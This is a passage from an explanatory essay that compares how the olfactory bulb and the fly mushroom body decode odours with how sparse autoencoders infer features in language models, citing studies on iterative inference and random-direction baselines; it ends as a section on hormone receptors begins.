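The olfactory bulb contains a loop that could carry out repeated corrections. Mitral cells take input from the glomeruli and excite granule cells, the most numerous cells in the bulb, which inhibit the mitral cells in return. In the model of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, the granule cells hold the current estimate ĉ of the odorant concentrations, and the activity of mitral cell j settles at

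pⱼ = rⱼ / (r₀ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢĉᵢ)

Here rⱼ is the input from receptor type j, and r₀ is the rate at which sensory neurons fire without an odorant. The denominator is the input that the estimate predicts. The mitral cell's activity is therefore 1 when the prediction is right and higher when the receptor is more active than predicted. In the simplest version, the estimate for odorant i changes at a rate proportional to

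Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ(pⱼ − 1) − λ

The estimate for an odorant rises when the receptors that bind it are more active than predicted. The constant λ pulls every estimate towards zero, much as the penalty λ‖z‖₁ does in a sparse autoencoder.

Once one odorant accounts for a receptor's activity, that activity is no longer evidence for the other odorants that bind the receptor. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the wet roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler.

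A simplified decoder that subtracts the predicted responses, instead of dividing by them, can be worked by hand. In the earlier toy-nose mixture, one odorant activates receptors 1 and 2 and the other activates receptors 1 and 3. Both have strength 1, so the four receptor responses are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Simple sums gave each of these odorants a score of 3, but also gave two absent odorants a score of 2. Suppose the decoder picks the first odorant and gives it the strength that fits best, 1.5. Subtracting the predicted responses leaves 0.5, −0.5, 1 and 0. The scores of those two absent odorants drop from 2 to 0.5, while the second odorant present has the highest score, 1.5, and gets a strength of 0.75. Further corrections bring the two strengths to 1.13 and 0.94, then to 1.03 and 0.98, and continue towards 1.

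Several details of the bulb fit the model. The model requires the connections between a mitral cell and a granule cell to be equally strong in both directions, and in the bulb both run through a single point of contact. Recorded mitral cells respond to an odour with a burst that decays to a lower level, as expected if the prediction catches up with the input. Arevian and colleagues found that one mitral cell's activity inhibits another by an amount that depends on how active the inhibited cell is. The model reproduces this, but a version that subtracts the prediction does not. These matches are qualitative, so other circuits might produce them too.

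The circuit's speed depends on how the granule cells encode the estimate. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated 300 receptor types and 1,000 possible odorants, with every odorant that was present at the same concentration. They drew the sensing matrix from the Gamma distribution described earlier, which they had fitted to the responses of 228 mouse glomeruli to 32 odorants. They compared a code with one granule cell per odorant, a code that spread each estimate over many cells at random, and a code that spread the estimates in a way that compensated for the overlaps between odorants. They counted an odorant as detected if its estimated concentration was more than half the true one. The table gives roughly how many odorants could be present before the circuit missed more than half of them.

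| Code in the granule cells | After 0.2 seconds (one sniff) | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per odorant | Only a few | 20 |
| Distributed at random | 10 to 20 | 50 to 60 |
| Distributed to match receptor overlaps | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 |

The overlaps slow the circuit because they come mostly from a component that all odorants share. In a linear version of the circuit with these numbers of receptors and odorants, and the average cosine of 0.27 calculated earlier, corrections along the shared component are roughly 100 times as strong as those along a typical other direction. The circuit would therefore estimate the total amount of odour quickly but identify the odorants slowly. The matched code evens out these speeds, but it needs connections of both signs between mitral and granule cells. The known synapses between them do not provide these, so other cell types would have to supply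 part of the wiring.

Allowing a model to miss half of the odorants is generous. Jiang and colleagues used stricter scoring and found that their comparison version of the 2023 model reliably detected at most 25 odorants and took seconds to settle. Their own model, which estimates separately whether an odorant is present and how concentrated it is, detected about 50 odorants out of 1,000 and settled in about 0.1 seconds. It failed abruptly when more than about 50 were present, while the older model got worse gradually. The new model also returned to using separate granule cells for each odorant, which seems inconsistent with recordings from the olfactory bulb.

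### Ruling odorants out

A typical receptor binds many odorants, so an active receptor doesn't show which of them is present. If the receptor is silent, that is evidence that none of them are. *What the odor is not* (Singh, Tchernookov and Balasubramanian, 2019) describes a decoder based on this difference. In its model, a receptor is active if it binds at least one odorant in the mixture and silent otherwise. The decoder rules out every odorant that binds to a silent receptor and counts the rest as present. As long as each odorant binds at least one receptor, the decoder never misses an odorant, so its only errors are counting absent odorants as present.

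In the toy nose, the odorant for receptors 1 and 2 leaves receptors 3 and 4 silent. Each of the other five odorants binds receptor 3 or 4, so the rule eliminates all five and leaves only the correct one. If the odorant for receptors 1 and 3 is also present, only receptor 4 is silent. The rule then eliminates the three odorants that bind receptor 4 but leaves one false candidate, the odorant for receptors 2 and 3. Two odorants with no receptor in common activate all four receptors, so the rule eliminates none of the six.

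Elimination can also make it possible to work out concentrations. The mixture with one false candidate started with six unknown concentrations and four responses, and elimination leaves three unknowns and three active receptors. The responses of 2, 1 and 1 then have only one solution, in which the two odorants present have strength 1 and the false candidate has strength 0. Singh and colleagues generalise this to larger noses. The method works whenever elimination leaves no more candidates than active receptors.

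For a larger nose, suppose that each of m receptor types binds each odorant with probability s, independently of the rest, and that k odorants are present. A receptor rules out a particular absent odorant if it binds that odorant and none of the k present. The first condition has probability s and the second (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance that no receptor rules the odorant out is therefore

(1 − s(1 − s)ᵏ)ᵐ

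With m = 300 and s = 0.05, this is 0.00011 for ten odorants and 0.0044 for twenty. Out of 10,000 possible odorants, about 1 false candidate remains in the first case and about 44 in the second. The result depends heavily on how broadly the receptors respond:

| Share of receptors that bind an odorant, s | False candidates with 10 odorants present | False candidates with 20 odorants present |
|---|---|---|
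| 5% | 1.1 | 44 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 250 |
| 30% | 780 | 9,300 |

*A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System*, which uses the same formula in different notation, shows that the false-positive rate is lowest when s = 1/(k + 1). For ten odorants, this value of s is about 9%, close to the 7% that maximised information in the on/off model of Zwicker, Murugan and Brenner. When s is 30%, the top of the range that Reddy and colleagues report for glomeruli, too few receptors stay silent for elimination to be of much use with ten-odorant mixtures.

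Singh and colleagues consider elimination also workable for flies, which have about 50 receptor types that each respond to about 14% of odorants. But with those values and 10,000 possible odorants, the formula gives about 16 false candidates for a single odorant and about 94 for a mixture of three. Elimination could still work for a fly if only a few hundred odorants matter to it.

Odorants also vary widely around the average. With 300 receptors, s = 0.05 and ten odorants present, an odorant typically binds 15 receptors, but a typical false candidate binds only about six, because an odorant that binds few receptors has few chances to be ruled out. Real binding is also not independent. Chemically similar odorants tend to share receptors, so false candidates should often resemble odorants that are present.

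Elimination also relies on an odorant activating every receptor it binds. Antagonism, which Zak and colleagues found to be widespread in mice, breaks this rule because a receptor can be silent even when an odorant that normally activates it is present. The decoder would then wrongly rule out that odorant.

Singh and colleagues tested their decoder against a 2014 experiment in which Rokni and colleagues had mice report whether a mixture contained a target odorant. With 1,000 receptor types, s = 0.05 and 10,000 possible odorants, the decoder alone is almost perfect up to about 27 components and then fails sharply. When they added noise to the mouse's decision, the model matched the animals' slow decline in performance as mixtures grew. That match is weak evidence for elimination, because they estimated the noise from the same behaviour. A much better test would be to check their prediction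 that performance drops suddenly beyond 27 components and reaches chance at about 37.

### Decoding in a single pass

Elimination can be done in one step if each odorant has a readout cell that is connected to all the receptors that bind it and is active only when all of them are active. A single silent receptor keeps the cell silent, so these cells give exactly the same answer as elimination. Yilun Zhang and Tatyana Sharpee proposed this design in 2016 in *A Robust Feedforward Model*. For sparse mixtures, it needs about twice as many receptor types as the theoretical minimum for on/off responses.

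A cell that responds only when all its inputs are active rarely reports an absent odorant, but it misses a present one if noise silences even one input. For example, suppose an odorant binds 15 receptor types, and mixtures contain ten odorants with s = 0.05. When the odorant is absent, each of its receptors is active with probability 0.4, and all 15 are active together in about one in a million mixtures. If the cell needs only 12 active receptors, it gives a false report in about one in 500. But if noise silences each active receptor 5% of the time, a cell that needs all 15 misses the odorant in 54% of the mixtures that contain it, while a cell that needs 12 misses it in only 0.5%. Zhang and Sharpee expect real cells to use a threshold below 100% for this reason.

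Mice could still tell odours and simple mixtures apart after researchers removed or disabled most of their glomeruli, which also points to flexible thresholds. Strict readout cells would fail after much less damage. If a random tenth of the receptor types were lost, an odorant that binds 15 types would keep all of them only 21% of the time, so strict cells would miss nearly four in five such odorants. Zhang and Sharpee assume that the cells adjust their thresholds to their remaining inputs, in which case 200 to 300 of a mouse's 1,000 receptor types would be enough.

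Singh and colleagues propose blocking one receptor type as a test. They predict that the animal will then behave as if every odorant that binds to that receptor were absent. The evidence from damaged noses suggests that this effect would be weak, or would fade as the animal adjusts.

Receptors that are always active do less harm. In genetically altered mice whose sensory neurons mostly carried one receptor, M71, the odorant acetophenone activated half of the glomeruli, but the mice could still detect other odours in its presence. A receptor that is always active can't help rule out absent odorants, but it never wrongly rules out one that is present. In the model, a nose with half its receptors always active is therefore equivalent to one with half as many receptors.

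The model also requires each readout cell to connect to the receptors that its odorant activates. In flies, an odorant strongly activates about 9% of glomeruli, and a mushroom body cell connects to between 6.5% and 12.5% of them. The percentages are similar, as the model predicts, but this does not show that the cells connect to the right glomeruli.

### What one pass costs a sparse autoencoder

A standard sparse autoencoder computes its latents z in one step, with a linear map and a ReLU. Sparse coding, the older method, searches for the best z separately for each input, which takes many steps. The autoencoder's encoder learns to approximate the result of that search. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders this way and uses the term "amortization gap" for the accuracy lost in the approximation.

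O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap cannot be zero if the encoder has to recover every list with up to two active features. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its readout before the ReLU must be 1 and all the others must be zero or negative. The same holds for feature 2. If both are active, these pre-ReLU readouts add, so feature 1's readout is 1 plus feature 2's contribution. It must still equal 1, so that contribution must be zero. Repeating the argument for every pair shows that all the interference must be zero. The table of readouts then has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which requires d independent directions, but the activation vector has only m.

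Sparse optimization can recover these features exactly if the directions are suitable, so the failure comes from the encoder rather than from lost information. The proof covers every possible combination, however rare, so an encoder can still do well on the common ones, just as the single-pass model of smell works for most mixtures.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap using activations generated from known features, starting with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and the latents that best matched them. When the methods had to learn both the feature directions and the encoding, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others. An encoder with an extra hidden layer did only slightly better than the standard one in that test, but it scored about 0.1 higher when training supplied the true feature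 values. That advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time.

The results on a real language model were different. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. For each method, a newer language model wrote descriptions of 500 latents, and a second copy of that model used each description to predict which words would activate the latent. The median score for these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.6 for both the standard autoencoder and sparse coding, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. The best method still made a single pass through the encoder, but with more computation. O'Neill and colleagues think sparse coding did poorly because they had not tuned it well.

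### Autoencoders that repeat their inference

Matching pursuit, the procedure worked by hand for the toy nose, is one way to build explaining away into an autoencoder. The encoder picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses it to find features at several levels of a hierarchy, where a general feature and a more specific one are active together. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it can extract correlated features, and every added latent improves the reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder also makes latents compete, but it selects them all from one set of scores instead of recalculating the scores after each subtraction.

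Better inference helps only if the learned directions are right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on activations with known features, using combinations that did not appear in training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and the test would pair 1 with 3. Given the true directions, a classifier using the output of an iterative decoder called FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, which were often substantially wrong, FISTA recovered the features hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder.

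Using FISTA while learning the directions solved the problem only at small scale. With 100 features, it recovered them almost perfectly from about 1,000 training examples, but with 5,000 features the learned directions were also poor. On text classification with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, this method averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. The test used ordinary text, so it did not measure how the methods handle unfamiliar combinations.

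*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that most of its autoencoders' shortfall on larger language models came from the encoder, and that an iterative decoder using the same directions largely removed it. This seems to contradict the finding about learned directions, but both results can hold because they rest on different measures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* mainly measures how well the latents reconstruct the activations, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues measure whether the latents match the true features. A thorough search can reconstruct a vector well even from wrong directions. Vafaii and colleagues cite a similar result for matching pursuit on Gemma-2-2B, where reconstruction improved but the latents were worse at detecting concepts.

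The strongest evidence for repeated inference comes from BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduce. BeFOND gives each latent a probability of being active and adjusts these probabilities over ten rounds by comparing the activation vector with its current reconstruction, so latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. It has no separate encoder. Vafaii and colleagues also prove that a single weighted sum, followed by any function, cannot give the exact probability that a feature is present if its direction partly overlaps with another's.

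On artificial data, reducing the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed made the features' directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, BeFOND's lead over one-pass autoencoders in recovering the true directions grew, and removing the interactions between its latents hurt its performance more. This supports the idea that explaining away is part of the reason for its lead.

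They compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B by changing one attribute in the model's activations and checking whether others stayed the same. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best one-pass autoencoder with the same training budget scored 0.748. Another iterative method, which learns directions in a conventional way, scored 0.685. Repeating the inference therefore can't fully explain BeFOND's advantage, and some of it must come from how BeFOND learns. David Klindt co-wrote the studies by O'Neill, Barin-Pacela and Vafaii and their colleagues, so their support for sparse coding is not entirely independent.

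### Where the biological decoders could help

If networks resemble the olfactory bulb in this respect, repeated inference should help most for features that overlap strongly and are often active together, because other features produce little interference to correct. BeFOND's results support the prediction about overlap, but the prediction about features being active together has been tested less, partly because O'Neill and colleagues used features that occur independently.

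Repeated inference could have less of an advantage when features appear in familiar combinations. A one-pass encoder can learn that two features usually occur together and adjust its weights, and the network itself may give them similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for "December" and "Christmas". The advantage might then appear mainly when a feature occurs without the features that usually accompany it, as in "Christmas in July".

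The bulb model also suggests that if feature directions share a large common component, an iterative encoder that compensates for the overlaps should settle in fewer steps than one that treats all directions alike. The reduction would be smaller in layers without such a component.

Elimination leads to a different prediction, that inactive neurons carry evidence current autoencoders use poorly. In the toy nose, the odorant that binds receptors 1 and 2 gives the responses 3, 3, 0 and 0 at strength 3. Adding the responses of receptors 1 and 3 gives a score of 3 for the odorant that binds them, even though it is absent. If that odorant were present alone at strength 1, its score would be only 2. No threshold on this sum can accept the weak odorant and reject the absent one, but receptor 3's zero response rules out the absent one. A standard encoder can give some neurons negative weights, which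 helps in this example, but it still adds up evidence and cannot rule out a feature from one inactive neuron regardless of how active the others are.

This prediction applies only where zero means that nothing has excited the neuron. In a network, a feature with a negative weight can silence a neuron that another feature would activate, much as an antagonist does. The experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma described here also used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Its entries can be positive or negative, so zero has no special meaning there. Elimination is more likely to work in the layer right after a ReLU, and only for features that reliably activate the same neurons whatever else is present.

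## Spreading a compressed code over many rarely active neurons

A fly that has learned to avoid an odour must recognise it, but does not need to know which odorants it contains. The mushroom body suits this simpler task. It spreads the signals of about 50 glomeruli over some 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, only a few of which are active at a time. No single Kenyon cell has to represent an odorant. A sparse autoencoder also expands a code and makes it sparse, but researchers want each of its latents to mean something.

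### The path through the mushroom body

*Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports 54 glomeruli, about 150 projection neurons and about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the fly's brain. Each Kenyon cell takes input from about six projection neurons. There are 15.9 million ways to choose six channels out of 50, so nearly every Kenyon cell can have its own combination.

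On each side of the fly's brain, a neuron called APL forms the same inhibitory loop with the Kenyon cells as the giant neuron does in the locust. Only the roughly 5 to 15% of Kenyon cells with the strongest input stay active. The Kenyon cells converge on a few dozen output neurons, which steer the fly towards an odour or away from it. Learning mainly changes the connections between the Kenyon cells and these output neurons.

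### Why expansion needs a threshold

Suppose that in the toy nose with four receptors, the odorant that activates receptors 1 and 2 and the one that activates 3 and 4 signal food, while the odorant that activates 1 and 3 and the one that activates 2 and 4 signal danger. A linear readout scores each odorant by adding the weights of its receptors, so the two food scores and the two danger scores have the same total, the sum of all four weights. No choice of weights can therefore put both food odorants above a threshold and both danger odorants below it.

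If we add six Kenyon cells, one for each pair of receptors, and each is active only when both of its inputs are, then every odorant activates exactly one cell. A linear readout can then learn any labels for the six odorants. Without this threshold, the extra cells would not help the readout, because each would only add two receptor responses, and any weighted sum of the cells would still be a weighted sum of the four receptors.

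Expansion cannot restore information lost at the receptors. The mixtures that activate all four receptors equally also activate all six Kenyon cells, so they remain indistinguishable.

For larger codes, a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that a linear readout of N units can usually learn an arbitrary division of up to about 2N patterns into two classes. That is about 100 odours for 50 channels and 4,000 for 2,000 Kenyon cells, if there is no noise and the patterns use all the available dimensions.

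The threshold also reduces the overlap between similar odours. Suppose two odours each activate 25 of 50 channels, with 20 in common. Each Kenyon cell samples six channels at random and is active if at least a threshold number of them are active. Stronger inhibition corresponds to a higher threshold.

| Active inputs a cell needs, out of six | Kenyon cells active for each odour | Share of those also active for the other odour |
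|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 81% |
| 4 | 33% | 63% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 42% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 22% |

With a threshold of five, each odour activates about 190 of the 2,000 cells, and the overlap drops from 80% in the glomeruli to 42% among these cells. Few cells respond to both odours because such a cell must get almost all of its inputs from the 20 shared channels.

By this measure the best code would have a single active cell per odour. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* gives two reasons why flies don't use such a code. It could represent only as many odours as there are cells, and a fly would miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond. Flies must also recognise an odour that varies slightly between encounters, and some overlap helps them do this.

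### How flies wire and inhibit the cells

In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no pattern in the combinations of glomeruli that fed them. The wiring also differs from fly to fly. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) report that flies can learn arbitrary patterns of input as cues, as well as real odours. Evolution therefore could not have assigned a fixed meaning to a given Kenyon cell.

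The output neurons nevertheless respond in much the same way in different flies. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) attribute this to convergence. Each output neuron pools input from so many Kenyon cells that their individual differences average out, even before the fly has learned anything.

Later work found that the wiring is not purely random. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared a map of the connections with random wiring. Some projection neurons that respond to food odours converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance.

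The number of inputs per cell also seems to matter. In 2017, Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues calculated how it affects the dimension of the Kenyon cells' activity,

dim = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which describes how the cells vary together. If 2,000 cells vary independently and equally, the dimension is 2,000, and if they all rise and fall together it is 1. With one input each, there could be only 50 kinds of cell. With very many inputs, every cell would respond to something close to the average of all channels. Litwin-Kumar's team found that the dimension peaks at a small number of inputs, close to the number in real flies.

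Two maps of fly brains provide a test of this theory. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that one type of Kenyon cell is more numerous in one of the two brains, where each cell samples fewer channels. When the researchers put each brain's cell counts into the theory, the optimal number of channels per cell was also lower for the brain with more cells. The locust is an exception to the pattern of few inputs per cell. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* reports that each locust Kenyon cell samples about 400 of 800 projection neurons. Sampling half of them maximizes the number of possible input combinations, but two cells typically share 200 inputs.

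In 2014, Andrew Lin and colleagues tested the role of inhibition in living flies. When they disrupted the loop between the Kenyon cells and APL, more Kenyon cells responded to each odour and the responses to different odours became more alike. The flies could no longer learn to tell similar odours apart, but they could still learn to distinguish dissimilar ones. This fits the table of thresholds, since the responses to dissimilar odours overlap little to begin with.

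In simulations, a fixed expansion can support a great deal of learning. In *Seemingly Redundant Modules Enhance Robust Odor Learning in Fruit Flies*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 channels and 2,000 Kenyon cells with six inputs each, and trained only the connections to the output neurons. The model identified 1,000 odours with 91.7% accuracy and 10,000 with 74.7%. Adding inhibition between the channels, one stage before the Kenyon cells, raised the accuracy for 1,000 odours to 98.3%. Inhibition helped more with moderate noise, raising accuracy from 74.6% to 91.9%, but with the strongest noise it lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 53.8%. This inhibition is separate from the APL loop that Lin's team disrupted, which Li's team did not simulate.

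### Why disorder helps

Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues (2022), in *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors*, argue that smell benefits from disorder both in what the receptors bind and in what the Kenyon cells sample. For the receptors, they used measured responses of 24 fly receptor types to 110 odorants. They assumed that the response to a mixture is the sum of the responses to its odorants, and used sparse optimization from compressed sensing to try to recover the mixture's composition. Recovery was almost perfect for 67% of mixtures with up to five odorants.

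Scrambling the measured responses among receptors and odorants did not change the accuracy, so accuracy depended on the overall spread of response strengths rather than on which receptor binds which odorant. Performance was close to that of ideal random receptors and much better than with receptors that each responded to only five odorants. Weak responses also carried information, but the strongest 20 to 30% provided most of the benefit.

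Krishnamurthy and colleagues also measured how well the receptor code preserves distances, meaning how reliably similar mixtures produce similar responses and different mixtures produce different ones. They simulated larger noses with the same statistics and found that the code distorted distances more as they made the receptors more redundant. These results depend on a receptor's response to a mixture being the sum of its responses to the components. In real receptors, saturation and antagonism prevent this, at least at high concentrations.

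A code may be hard to learn from even if sparse optimization can recover every odorant from it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues labelled mixtures at random as attractive or repulsive, and as the number of mixtures grew, the accuracy of a linear readout of the 24 receptor types soon fell to chance. Cover's limit for a linear readout of 24 units is about 48 randomly labelled mixtures.

They then added Kenyon cells that each sampled eight random glomeruli, with a threshold that left 15% of them active. A readout of any 150 of these cells, with only about 23 active at a time, could classify 230 mixtures of 25 odorants almost perfectly, which is within Cover's limit of about 300. Real flies may need even fewer cells. Palmer's *Odor Encoder* describes a 2013 experiment in which the activity of as few as 25 mushroom body neurons was enough to tell odours apart.

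To test whether the wiring has to be disordered, the team made a third of the Kenyon cells prefer a third of the glomeruli. This hardly affected classification without noise, but made it substantially worse when the receptors were noisy. Structured wiring concentrates the input in a few directions, and noise in those directions then strongly affects the most active cells. By this reasoning, the bias towards food odours that Zheng's team found should make flies somewhat more sensitive to noise. The bias could still be worthwhile if telling food odours apart matters more to a fly than telling average odours apart, a difference the model does not include.

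Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no evidence that Kenyon cells represent which odorants are present. In their random circuit, a cell responds to whatever drives enough of its inputs, and the readout learns how to use that response. In Zhang and Sharpee's account, by contrast, each readout cell stands for one odorant.

### Algorithms that copy the fly

In 2017, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha turned the fly's circuit into a method for similarity search, which means finding the items in a large collection that most resemble a given one. Search programs often give each item a short code, or hash, so that similar items get similar codes. The usual method reduces the number of dimensions by multiplying the data by a dense random matrix. The fly's version increases the number of dimensions with sparse random connections and keeps only the most active units. It found similar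 images and words more accurately, especially with short codes.

The fly's circuit also helps networks learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. In a test Bricken describes, networks learned to recognise new kinds of object in five stages. A model based on the fly did slightly better than Bricken's method, which is inspired by the cerebellum and also keeps only the most active neurons. Bricken's method did better than the fly model when he combined it with a technique that protects important weights. An ordinary ReLU network did poorly.

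*Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* is weaker evidence. Its olfactory designs copy the narrowing from receptors to glomeruli but not the expansion that follows. With 1,000 training sentences, at least one of these designs had the best average score in each of six languages, but comparing the best of several designs makes that result more likely. For most languages, the lead over a plain narrow layer was close to zero, with Bangla as the main exception.

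The success of these designs shows that the fly's circuit is useful for some tasks. Because engineers chose the designs, their success is not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar inside a language model.

### Autoencoders with near-random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders that expand Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions into 73,728 latents. This 32-fold expansion is close to the fly's 40-fold one, but the autoencoders' code is far sparser, with typically 160 latents active. If a random expansion is enough for good readout in the fly, an autoencoder might also pass readout tests without having found the network's features.

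Korznikov and colleagues first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data, where they knew the features. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

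On real activations nobody knows the true features, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped ones. In one, the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, stayed frozen at random values. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder stayed frozen, so that chance determined which inputs each latent responds to. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12:

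| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a text's language, from the best one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The team also used language-model descriptions of the latents to score their interpretability, much as O'Neill and colleagues did. Fully trained latents scored 0.90, and latents kept near their random starting values scored 0.88.

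The result is weaker than the headline comparison suggests, because that comparison sets the trained autoencoder against whichever restricted baseline did best on each measure. The baseline probing score comes from the autoencoder with a frozen decoder, and the baseline editing score from the one whose decoder was kept near its initial values. No single baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every measure. In significance tests across models and layers, the trained autoencoders explained more variance in all 30 comparisons and were better at one-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

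The autoencoders with frozen parts also learned a good deal because, as Shi and colleagues point out, their other parts were still trained. This matters most for probing and interpretability, which depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen.

A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, while a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with any given feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable cosine to about 0.31, the score for one-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the score for causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores therefore don't depend on the full range of movement, but they don't come from purely random directions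 either.

Some of the gaps are too small for the tests to measure reliably. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran such tests repeatedly on one unchanged autoencoder for the same layer. A difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 in one-latent probing or 0.016 in interpretability. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.03 in probing could therefore be noise, but its small deficit in interpretability is probably real.

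The results on causal editing are the most mixed. Shi and colleagues note that trained and handicapped autoencoders all scored near 0.5 on the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama, so their scores differ clearly only at layer 12. They also cite work by Makelov and colleagues on a known circuit in GPT-2, where a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones when the task was to control the model's output by editing only a few latents.

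Other controls support the main concern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often score about as well on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that descriptions of latents also scored about as well for a random GPT-2 as for the trained one, but the random model's latents did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different start, as latents from trained models often do. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of directions had a match in a second training run when the autoencoder had 512 latents, and 55% when it had 32,768. Reappearance shows that a direction depends on the activations and not on the random start, though autoencoders could repeat the same mistake.

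### When easy readout and true recovery come apart

If autoencoders resemble the mushroom body in this respect, they could make concepts easy to read out without recovering the true features. Replacing an autoencoder's learned directions with random ones, while keeping a threshold, should still let a linear readout detect most concepts, even though the latents would match the features no better than chance. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap in artificial data, but between reconstruction and recovery. Chanin's tests are closer to this prediction. According to Shi and colleagues, probing for single known features was nearly perfect across a set of autoencoders trained on artificial data, even though their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

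The fly's random code spreads information over many cells, and Krishnamurthy's readout used 150 of them. This suggests that a random expansion should do worst when the readout may use only one latent, and catch up as it uses more. *SAE-Audit* (2026) predicts properties of clinical trials from a language model's activations. It includes a control much like the fly's circuit, which uses random directions and keeps only the 24 most active for each word or word fragment. To predict a trial's sample size, a linear method that drops unneeded inputs kept 107 autoencoder latents but 408 random directions.

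The results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest the opposite. When probes used five latents instead of one, the deficit grew from 0.03 to 0.05 for the frozen decoder, from 0.06 to 0.13 for directions kept near their start, and from 0.08 to 0.12 for the frozen encoder. Five latents may be too few for the fly's advantage to appear. If the deficit were still growing at several hundred latents, the analogy would be wrong on this point.

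The prediction could also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A readout can learn to use random cells for the odours it was trained on, but there is no reason to expect it to work on new combinations of features unless the code keeps those features apart. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that autoencoders with poorly learned directions did badly on such combinations. A readout may therefore work well despite poor recovery of the features only when the test data resemble the training data, as they do in most of the benchmarks that Korznikov and colleagues used.

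## How the body keeps hormones that share receptors apart

All olfactory channels reach the mushroom body, where a readout can learn to combine them. Hormones have no such central decoder, so each kidney cell has to respond to the right hormone by itself, even when a much more abundant hormone fits the same receptor.

### Cortisol and aldosterone at one receptor

Aldosterone makes the kidney retain sodium and excrete potassium. It acts through the mineralocorticoid receptor, a protein inside the cell that turns genes on and off. In 1987, Arriza and colleagues cloned this receptor and found that it binds cortisol at least as strongly as it binds aldosterone. *Glucocorticoids and renal Na+ transport* gives a dissociation constant of 0.5 to 3 nanomolar (nM) for both hormones. The dissociation constant is the concentration at which a hormone on its own occupies half of the receptors, so a lower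 value means stronger binding.

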